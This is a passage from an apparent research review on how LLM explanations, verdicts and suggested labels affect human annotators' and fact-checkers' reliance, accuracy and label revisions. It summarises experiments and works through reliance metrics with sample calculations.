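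Other studies also find that explanations make wrong answers more credible as well as right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect LLM answers, raised people's confidence and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. In Wang and colleagues' study of political news, annotators became more confident after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation, whether or not the label matched the one assigned to the article's publisher.

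### When explanations help people find errors

The best evidence that rationales can inform people comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, after the researchers chose questions on which ChatGPT-5 was right six times out of ten. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and some also saw its explanations.

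| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the LLM's explanations corrected more of the AI's errors than students without explanations, so the explanations did more than make the AI seem credible. They still left over half of the errors uncorrected, but their overall accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%. The LLM's explanations also worked better than explanations written by experts, which gave 55.5% accuracy. Each group had 20 students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

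Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students chose the missing panel in a pattern, then saw an AI's answer, and then either a text or a heatmap explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas someone solving a puzzle has to translate the words into shapes. On an LSAT question, a reader can also check each step of the explanation against the passage. But the experiments used different models and explanations for the two tasks, so they can't show which difference mattered.

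An annotator labeling a library comment, like someone answering an LSAT question, has the whole text and can check a rationale against it. Unlike on the LSAT, though, a valid argument doesn't settle the label. She can confirm that the writer mentions a bus stop, but she still has to decide whether an implied danger is enough for "safety". The LSAT result therefore gives more reason to expect that rationales will help annotators catch misquotations and faulty steps than that they will settle borderline cases.

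### Convincingly wrong explanations

An earlier experiment shows how badly people can do when they can't check an explanation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers whether claims were true or false. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool people. Sixteen crowdworkers worked unaided, and another sixteen read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation.

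People's average accuracy was 59% unaided and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, but the effect depended on whether ChatGPT was right. When it was right, explanations raised accuracy from 61% to 87%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, which is worse than chance. People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have been more suspicious of them.

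Crowdworkers who followed wrong explanations often said that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted sources, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who resisted had mostly noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself. In one case, it labeled as false a claim that a man died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed the claim. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes but also leave fewer such clues.

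Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused some of the drop to 35%. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the explanation's effect. In that study, 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles, and 30% of the facts were wrong. Everyone saw the AI's answers. People who also saw an LLM's explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for people who saw the full article, and were worse at spotting errors. But they couldn't see the article, so the explanation both influenced them and replaced the evidence they needed.

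*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could also consult evidence, and they often used it to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Annotators usually have the item in front of them, and going back to read it should similarly help them identify misleading rationales.

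### How persuasive current models are

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or older models, and later models are better at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the political issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses.

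The debaters moved people's attitudes 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely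 correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and the models were instructed to persuade, so the effects don't carry over directly to a two-sentence rationale. Still, the results suggest that a project should keep rationales short, because the annotator may accept each added claim without checking it. Wang and colleagues similarly found that detailed explanations changed more labels than brief ones. Short rationales aren't harmless, however. The AI that wrote short messages was as persuasive as the coached debaters, and Palta and colleagues' rationales were at most two sentences long.

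Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading would do little to correct annotations, because the software stores a label as soon as the annotator chooses it.

### Showing reasons on both sides

If reasons for one side sway people toward it, an obvious remedy is to show reasons for the other side too. Si and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. Readers saw the two arguments side by side, with no overall verdict.

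| | One explanation | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the single explanation was right | 87% | 73% |
| Accuracy when the single explanation was wrong | 35% | 56% |

Showing both sides prevented many errors when ChatGPT was wrong but caused new ones when it was right. Which display is better depends on how often the model is right. If $p$ is the share of items on which the single explanation is right, the two displays give equal accuracy when

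$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 0.60$. Above 60%, a single explanation produces more correct answers overall. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, where showing both sides would cost about six percentage points. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse model, and the figures come from only 16 people per display, so 60% is a rough guide.

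A project that wants annotators to catch the model's mistakes may accept more errors overall to get a better second opinion. But the experiment can't show that the opposing argument caused the improvement, because the two-sided display also removed the verdict. Readers did no better with the two-sided display than with relevant Wikipedia passages and no verdict.

Readers' comments also suggest that they weren't always weighing evidence. About 42% of their judgements rested on which side seemed more convincing, which can favour the better-written argument. In another 27%, ChatGPT had failed to argue the side it was given, so both arguments reached the same conclusion and readers accepted it. Readers would not have that clue with a model that can argue any side well.

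In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to identify fake hotel reviews. Participants saw a model's prediction with the words that supported it highlighted, and some also saw a second model's opposite prediction with its own highlighted words. Those who saw both predictions followed the first model's wrong predictions less often than those who saw only the first, with no significant loss of accuracy.

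People followed significantly more wrong predictions when a single model highlighted words for and against its prediction than when they saw two models disagree. A likely reason is that disagreement between models shows people that the case is uncertain, whereas a single model's prediction still looks settled even with some contrary words highlighted. An annotation project could show this kind of disagreement only on items where its models disagree. In this study that was every review, because the researchers had selected only reviews on which the models disagreed.

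Showing both sides can also make a bad answer seem closer to a good one than it is. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers on Social IQA was about 1.8 points without rationales and 0.97 with rationales on both sides. On CommonsenseQA it shrank from about 1.9 to 1.46. Almost all of the change came from lower ratings for correct answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists "false balance", or treating both sides as reasonable when the evidence favours one, among the reasons people gave for disliking AI responses. For the library comment, a model could write a fluent case for "cost", although the comment never mentions money.

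Weighing evidence on both sides also takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against possible answers without recommending one, and warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. An annotator with hundreds of comments to label might skim both arguments and pick the one that sounds better. Debate, in which models also answer each other's arguments, would give her even more to read.

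Two-sided rationales make more sense for interpretive tasks than for factual ones, because both sides may have a good case. An annotator who read arguments for "safety" and "education" would be reminded that the comment mentions both the bus stop and the homework, and she could compare both arguments with the codebook. But the model, or whoever writes its prompt, still determines which labels get an argument. An annotator who reads a good case for each of these labels may never consider that the comment could be about access to a place to study.

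## Testing reliance when the item has a right answer

When a task has right answers, such as labelling a comment's stance, researchers can split the items by whether the model labelled them correctly, then compare annotators' accuracy with and without assistance in each group. Assistance that informs annotators should raise their accuracy where the model is right without lowering it where the model is wrong.

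### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Partial deference, like always following a good model, can raise an annotator's overall accuracy without teaching her anything. Suppose each comment either supports or opposes the closure. Let $h_R$ be her unaided accuracy on comments the model labels correctly, and $h_W$ her unaided accuracy on the others. If she adopts the model's label on a random share $d$ of comments and ignores it on the rest, her assisted accuracy in the two groups is

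$$a_R = h_R + d(1 - h_R), \qquad a_W = (1 - d)\,h_W$$

Say $h_R$ is 80%, $h_W$ is 60%, and she adopts the model's label half the time. Her accuracy rises to 90% where the model is right and falls to 30% where it is wrong. If the model is right on nine comments in ten, her overall accuracy still increases from 78% to 84%, although she catches half as many of the model's mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This overall gain needs the same caution, because people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice. The gain is therefore not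 evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Steady accuracy on items the model gets wrong isn't enough either, because an annotator who ignores the model would show it too. Researchers also need to know how annotators score on each group of items without the model's help, because the items a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. The emissions experiment lacked these unaided scores.

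### Two scores for people who change their minds

Comparing groups shows how accuracy changed but not who changed their answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have each person answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They calculate two scores from the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

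$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Suppose an annotator labels the stance of 100 library comments this way:

| Her first label | Model's label | Comments | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 |
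| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 9/15, also 60%. She ends up with 81 correct labels, compared with 75 on her own and 80 for the model. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the final result beats both the person and the AI working alone, as it does here.

She accepted 72 of the model's 80 correct labels, or 90%, but she had already chosen 60 of those herself, so they aren't evidence of how she uses advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, along with those where both the person and the AI start out wrong. With more than two labels, the second exclusion can leave out cases where a wrong suggestion helps, since it may prompt an annotator to reread the comment and find the right label. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, includes a classification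 that calls this outcome "beneficial under-reliance".

The two scores should be read together. An annotator who always adopts the model's label gets 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and one who never does gets the reverse. One who switches on a random 30% of disagreements gets about 30% and 70%. If an annotator switches without regard to who is right, her scores add up to about 100%, so only a higher total shows that she can tell good advice from bad. The annotator in the table has a total of 120%.

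Adding the scores changes how to interpret the results of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Half saw only an AI's prediction, while the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|
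| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Total | 101.5% | 108.3% |

The 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, seems to reflect a reluctance to switch at all. People who saw only the prediction switched in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. With highlights, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong. The rise in AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05), and final accuracy was still just 56%.

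Schemmer and colleagues had no re-reading control, so their scores can't separate people the AI helped from people who would have corrected themselves on a second look.

### Ten ways to present a fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared many kinds of assistance on a realistic task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the gold label.

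Their AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained for the job. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that reached this verdict as the model's confidence.

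Because the output came in separate parts, the researchers could show some and hide others. They set up ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 crowdworkers on average. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw a "debate" between two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

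The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

(Jain and colleagues state the last figure only in a chart. The 45% here follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

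Evidence without a verdict passed the test because it significantly improved accuracy where the model was right and showed no sign of harm where the model was wrong. Accuracy rose slightly in those cases, but the rise could be due to chance. Adding reasoning and verdicts gave the largest gain where the model was right and the largest loss where it was wrong. The gain and loss nearly cancelled out, and only evidence with search results significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

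Under the formula for random deference, raters would have had to adopt the model's verdict on about half the sentences to get from 71.3% to 86%, and their accuracy on the model's errors would have fallen to about 30%. It was actually about 45%, so even the fullest displays did something besides cause blind deference. Perhaps the reasoning exposed some mistakes, or people deferred mostly when they were unsure. For the evidence group, the same calculation predicts 44% accuracy where the model was wrong, far below the actual 64.0%.

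Verdicts seem to do the most harm when they come with supporting information. Raters did significantly worse on the model's errors when they saw its verdict with either a confidence score or the evidence and reasoning. The drop was not significant when they saw the verdict alone. A bare "inaccurate" gives a rater little reason to abandon her own view, but a confidence score or an argument makes the verdict look like the result of a careful check.

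The debate display avoided over-reliance but also failed to help where the model was right. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that raters were shown twice as much text as in the next longest display. Many may have ignored it. Search results without selected quotes had no clear effect either, so the help seems to have come from the model's choice of quotes.

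This choice could steer people too, if the model selected only quotes that favoured its own verdict, but there is no sign of this in the 64.0% figure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a different fact-checking study, also provides some support. In that study, people who used the evidence more reported relying less on the AI, and people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more. These are only correlations, and people who distrust an AI may be more likely to look for evidence.

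Neither warnings nor money stopped raters from being misled. All the displays warned that the information could be misleading. Jain and colleagues also promised additional groups of raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached at least 80% accuracy, a much stronger incentive than the small bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The bonus evidently made raters try harder, since unaided accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

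### Leaving uncertain items to people

The 280 sentences came from a procedure called routing, which assigns each item to the model or to people according to the model's confidence. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's answer when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the rest.

On the sentences left to people, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. These sentences make up about 15% of the collection, so the 10.8-point gain raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3% with routing.

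Routing also changes which display works best, because it leaves people with the items on which the model is least reliable. If $p$ is the share of verdicts that are right, the fullest display in the table produces as many correct ratings as evidence alone when

$$0.86p + 0.45(1 - p) = 0.793p + 0.64(1 - p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.74$. Above that, showing the verdict and reasoning would be better for overall accuracy, if people's behaviour stayed the same. On the routed sentences, $p$ was only 0.605.

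Routing reached 91.3% when the human raters had evidence to help them. This is one of the few results in which people and a model together clearly beat a model that was better than the people. But the evidence may have helped less than the figure suggests, because the run that produced it was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave of unaided raters. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have contributed. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the results, which tends to inflate the results slightly.

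A later wave gives a fairer comparison because practised raters worked with and without assistance at the same time. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer helped significantly. Routing reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%.

The evidence probably helped inexperienced raters because they were poor at finding it themselves. Once they could find it, the display added little except the model's opinion, which was often wrong on these sentences. An annotation project that tests its interface on newcomers in the first week could therefore keep using it long after it starts to do harm.

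### Two candidate answers

Routing depends on the model being less confident where it is wrong, and this was not true of every task in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 1,886 questions covered factual knowledge, long documents, difficult reasoning and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Routing between GPT-5-mini and unaided people improved on the model's 68.9% by only 0.4 points, well within the range of chance.

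People had little to add, since the model was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so routing questions by confidence was no better than routing them at random.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, would help on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. The model's usual answer was right on 46 of them.

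| | Unaided | With two candidate answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance. By Jain and colleagues' standard, it isn't, because the display helped where the model was right and made no clear difference where it was wrong. But unaided people were right on fewer than one in five of the questions the model got wrong, so they had few correct answers to lose.

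As further evidence for their view, Xu and colleagues report that when the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. Those who did were right less often (22.0%) than those who rejected both (28.9%). People chose whether to adopt a suggestion, so the difference in accuracy could partly reflect differences between the people who adopted one and those who didn't.

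People could adopt a suggestion from a wrong model and still be right. Xu and colleagues classified the model as right or wrong on each question by its most common answer over 20 runs, but people saw two candidates, either of which might be correct. Some of the 5.3 points may therefore come from people who picked a correct candidate on a question that counted as a model error.

An average that barely moves can hide losses on some items and gains on others, so it's worth looking at individual items too. On 15 of the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set, neither candidate was right, and the majority answer was right without assistance but wrong with it. The suggestions seem to have misled people on these questions. Many were tedious, such as long chains of logical expressions, and a ready-made answer was a tempting shortcut. On 18 other questions, the assisted majority was right although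 both candidates were wrong.

The same analysis found cases that look like clarification. Ten of the 24 questions on which people moved to a correct suggestion were about long stories. Xu and colleagues think the suggested answer gave people something to look for, so they could find the relevant passage and check it. They inferred this from the questions rather than from a record of what people read.

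People in every condition of the study could search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so even the unaided group may have had some AI help. Only 46 people worked with the candidate answers, so a few careful or careless participants could have shifted the results.

### Taking the model away

One sign of clarification is that people still apply a revision to new items without the model. Researchers can check this with a withdrawal test, in which people work with the model for a while, then continue without it.

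Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed that a model's errors can carry over in the same way. Their participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each came from a patient with an invented disease. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant "positive" and a majority of light cells meant "negative". The rule was reversed for the rest. Participants had to pass a practice round before starting.

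Some participants then saw a label from a supposed AI above each image. The label was always wrong for images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right for all other kinds. Unaided people misclassified only about 6% of the images the AI got wrong, so these images were not hard to classify.

In one experiment, people who saw the AI's labels got 35% of these images wrong. After the AI was removed, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never seen its labels. In another experiment, the error rate fell from 37% to 33% when the AI was removed, but the drop was not statistically significant. People who had worked with the AI were also more likely to classify new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its error.

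Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped looking closely while the AI was there and needed time to start again, or may have picked up a new standard from its labels. Neither explanation is clarification, since the images and the rule both supported the opposite answer. People made almost no errors on the other images even without help, so they had nothing useful to learn from this AI. The experiments therefore show that bias alone can produce a lasting shift, but not how much of such a shift is usually bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task.

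A better withdrawal test would include items that the model consistently got right and unaided people often got wrong, as well as items that the model consistently got wrong. Clarification should produce lasting gains on the first kind of item without lasting errors on the second. For stance labels, a model might be good at spotting irony but always label polite objections as "supports". An annotator who had understood its rationales would still notice irony after the model was withdrawn, and would still label polite objections correctly.

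Practice without the AI did little to protect participants from its mistakes. In the experiment where errors hardly fell, another group classified 40 images unaided before they saw the AI's labels. Their error rate on the critical images then rose from 7% to 37%. About 81% of all participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many followed it anyway. This suggests that a training period without the model is no substitute for having annotators label each item before they see the model's answer. The experiment didn't test that approach with this group, because they got the AI's label together with every new image.

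Warnings may work somewhat better here than they did for Akter and colleagues' six analysts. In the first experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the critical images while the AI was present, compared with 29% for people who weren't told this. After the AI was gone, the rates were 7% and 19%, a difference that was not significant. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the errors that continued after the AI was gone. In a third, people who read a warning still made more errors than people who had worked without the AI. Participants in these experiments could see the mistake by looking at the image, which makes a warning much easier to act on than it would be for a subtle error in a label.

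### Gold labels and sound evidence

All these tests depend on gold labels made without help from the model. The annotator had 81 correct labels out of 100, and the model had 80. Suppose the people who made the gold labels had started from the model's answers and missed ten of its mistakes. Suppose the annotator had first labelled all ten of those comments correctly, then kept her own label on six and switched to the model's on four. Scored against the faulty gold labels, she loses six points and gains four, for a total of 79, while the model gains ten and scores 90. The six correct labels she kept now count as errors, and a colleague who accepted every suggestion would appear to be the better annotator.

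Jain and colleagues used a separate group of trained fact-checkers for their gold labels, and they expect such labels to become harder to obtain as models approach or overtake experts. Using questions whose answers are known facts instead of raters' judgements is a partial remedy, but these questions may not resemble the items that a project needs to label.

Another difficulty is that the parts of a suggestion can be right or wrong separately. A fact-checker might find an accurate quote and draw the wrong verdict from it. Raters who saw only the quote would then have good evidence, even though the sentence is classed as a model error in the test. Jain and colleagues recognise that this could explain why evidence did no harm where the verdict was wrong. If so, much of the evidence their raters saw was good, so they were not resisting bad information.

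A correct prediction can also come with an incorrect explanation, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes. If an annotator switches to the correct stance because she believes an invented quotation, every test described here counts the switch as a success. Scoring quotes, reasoning and verdicts separately would catch this, but it would require far more gold labels.

Even then, the tests would work for the library comment's stance but not for its main argument, because nobody can sort defensible labels into right and wrong.

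## Testing revisions when several readings are defensible

Suppose three of five annotators label the library comment "education" and two label it "safety", so the gold label is "education". A sixth annotator also chooses "education", then switches to "safety" after seeing the model's suggestion. Schemmer and colleagues would score this as a case where the model misled her. If one of the three had chosen "safety" instead, the gold label would be "safety" and the same switch would count as good use of advice.

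Accuracy therefore can't distinguish clarification from assimilation on an interpretive task, however carefully the gold label is made. But researchers can study the switch without knowing which label is right. For example, they can ask whether the annotator would have changed her label on a second reading anyway, and whether she would have accepted any label the model proposed.

### A first label, then a second

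Researchers can use a two-stage design, in which the annotator labels each comment unaided, then sees the model's output and may revise the label. Because researchers keep both labels, they can see which annotators changed which labels, including any changes away from the model's answer.

Labelling first should also weaken anchoring. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw an AI summary and other users' reviews before giving their own ratings. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

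A drawback of two-stage studies is that people tend to stick to an answer they have recorded. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on reading medical images, found that participants who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. A two-stage study therefore probably underestimates how much suggestions change labels in projects that show them from the start.

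### Forty public comments

Najera and colleagues ran a two-stage study on 40 of their 1,260 comments about what food shops must stock. They deliberately drew half the sample from comments on which the four models gave three or four different themes or disagreed about the stance, even with an expert's list of themes to choose from. Such comments made up only about a fifth of the collection.

One annotator first described each comment in a short phrase, with no fixed list of labels. In the second stage, the annotator re-read the comment alongside that phrase and the labels and supporting quotes from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. The annotator had to explain every decision to keep or change the phrase. The instructions warned that a label could be wrong even if several models gave it.

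The researchers sorted the second labels into three outcomes. A second label is a hold if it expresses the same idea as the labeller's own first label, an absorb if it matches another labeller's first label instead, and novel if it matches neither. They sorted the models' second labels in the same way.

| Labeller | Hold | Absorb | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
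| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

The annotator moved to a different idea on 21 of the 40 comments, more often than any model did. Twelve of these revisions matched an idea from the models' first labels, and nine did not. Najera and colleagues conclude that the revisions frequently introduced framings the models had not produced. That would suggest that the models' labels led the annotator to think again rather than just copy them.

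In one comment, a convenience store worker opposed the rule because shops that must always display a set number of each product will end up with spoiled food. The annotator first wrote that the rules would restrict the stores' ability to operate. The models' labels referred to burdens on small shops, wasted stock and practicality. The annotator then changed the label to "Unworkable requirements for convenience stores" and noted that "the unworkable requirements label identified by the LLM helped guide the revision".

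The new label is more specific because it identifies what is wrong with the rule as well as whom the rule affects, and the worker's point about spoilage supports it. But in the note, the annotator credits a label and doesn't mention anything in the comment. The annotator may have understood the objection better or may just have preferred the model's phrase.

In the other comment, a trainee dietitian supported the rule because millions of families can't improve their health "due to financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". The annotator changed the label from "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people" to "Proposal improves population health outcomes". According to the note, a quote picked out by a model "showed me that the previous label had been too constricted to less-affluent people".

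This looks more like clarification, because the quote came from the comment, which mentions access as well as money. But "population health" may go too far the other way, since the writer is still talking about families who struggle to get healthy food.

### What the three outcomes leave out

A model's quote prompted the annotator's new label for the dietitian's comment, though no model had given the comment that label. A model can therefore influence a revision even when the new label matches no model's. An annotator who adopts a model's label may also have clarified their own reading rather than deferred to the model.

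A novel label may even come straight from a model. The annotator saw the models' labels from both stages, but a label counts as absorbed only if it matches one from the first stage. If Llama introduced an idea in the second stage and the annotator adopted it, the label would count as novel. Llama produced 12 novel labels in the second stage and Mistral produced 6, so the labels the annotator saw included at least one such idea for 12 to 18 of the 40 comments. Najera and colleagues checked some individual comments against both stages, but their count of nine is based only on the first, so it doesn't establish that the annotator's framings were absent from everything the models had produced.

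The annotator may also have overestimated how independent the models were. The list named the models behind each idea and put the most widely shared ideas first, and the annotator was told that the models had classified each comment independently. But the models had been shown one another's labels before the second stage, and they switched to another labeller's idea 34 times. An idea listed under three models could therefore have come from one model and been adopted by the other two.

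The outcomes also depend on what counts as the same idea. Najera and colleagues used software that represents each label as a list of numbers and groups labels whose numbers are similar enough. They chose the cut-off by checking whether the groups made sense. At that cut-off, half of Llama's second labels were novel, compared with 55% at a stricter one and 42.5% at a looser one. They then merged more groups by hand, going from 52 groups to 34, which is probably why the final table counts only 12 of Llama's 40 labels (30%) as novel. They give no such comparison for the annotator, so it's unclear how many of the annotator's nine novel labels would still count as novel under a different grouping.

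A hold can also hide a change, because an annotator can change her interpretation of a text without changing her label. On a third comment, the annotator rewrote "Increased Access to Healthy Food" as "Rules increase healthy food accessibility", which reasonably counts as a hold, but the similar wording doesn't show whether her interpretation stayed the same. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently.

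Najera and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off has no principled basis and that they had only one annotator. Another person might have kept 35 labels. The instructions told the annotator to re-read every comment, but the study had no control condition for re-reading without model output, so some of the 21 revisions might have happened anyway.

### How often people revise without a model

Annotators often change their labels even when they see nothing new. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, and each had two or three possible labels. People repeated their own answer only 74.2% of the time, not much more than the 66.7% agreement between different people. The researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about,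 so easier items would probably produce fewer changes.

Inconsistency on this scale can look like convergence. Suppose an annotator and a model disagree about whether a post is offensive. With only two labels, she can change hers only to the model's. If she changes about a quarter of her labels on a second reading, as people did on the offensive-language task, she will seem to have adopted the model's answer in about a quarter of their disagreements, even if she never saw it.

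When annotators have more labels to choose from, a smaller share of their changes will match the model's choice, but they may make more changes. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 annotators to look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 175 others, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch. On average they kept 65% of their technique labels.

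These changes were systematic. Annotators applied the technique called "Labeling" 46% more often the second time, and "Liking" 25% less often. If a model had also happened to apply "Labeling" often, the annotators would have appeared to be following the model.

The annotators also described people's intentions and reactions, and the likely consequences, in their own words. Their second descriptions were broader than their first in 40% to 47% of cases, and narrower in 21% to 28%. So revisions like the broadening from "less-affluent people" to "population" in the dietitian's comment are common even without model output. Practice on the other dialogues may explain some of this broadening, but an annotator who labels 40 comments also gets some practice.

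Re-reading can even bring annotators closer to each other. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had annotators rate how subjective texts were, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two annotators re-rated 250 of the texts, most of which had received very different scores. Their first scores for these texts were weakly correlated at best (the paper's text and table give different figures). Their second scores had a correlation of .678, higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores (.579 and .419).

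Neither annotator had seen a model's scores or knew that people had disagreed about most of the texts. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the change. Many of the texts with extreme disagreements had received an unusual score from somebody, and people are unlikely to repeat an unusual score. A project that shows suggestions only where the annotator and the model disagree selects its items in a similar way, so re-reading alone should produce some convergence.

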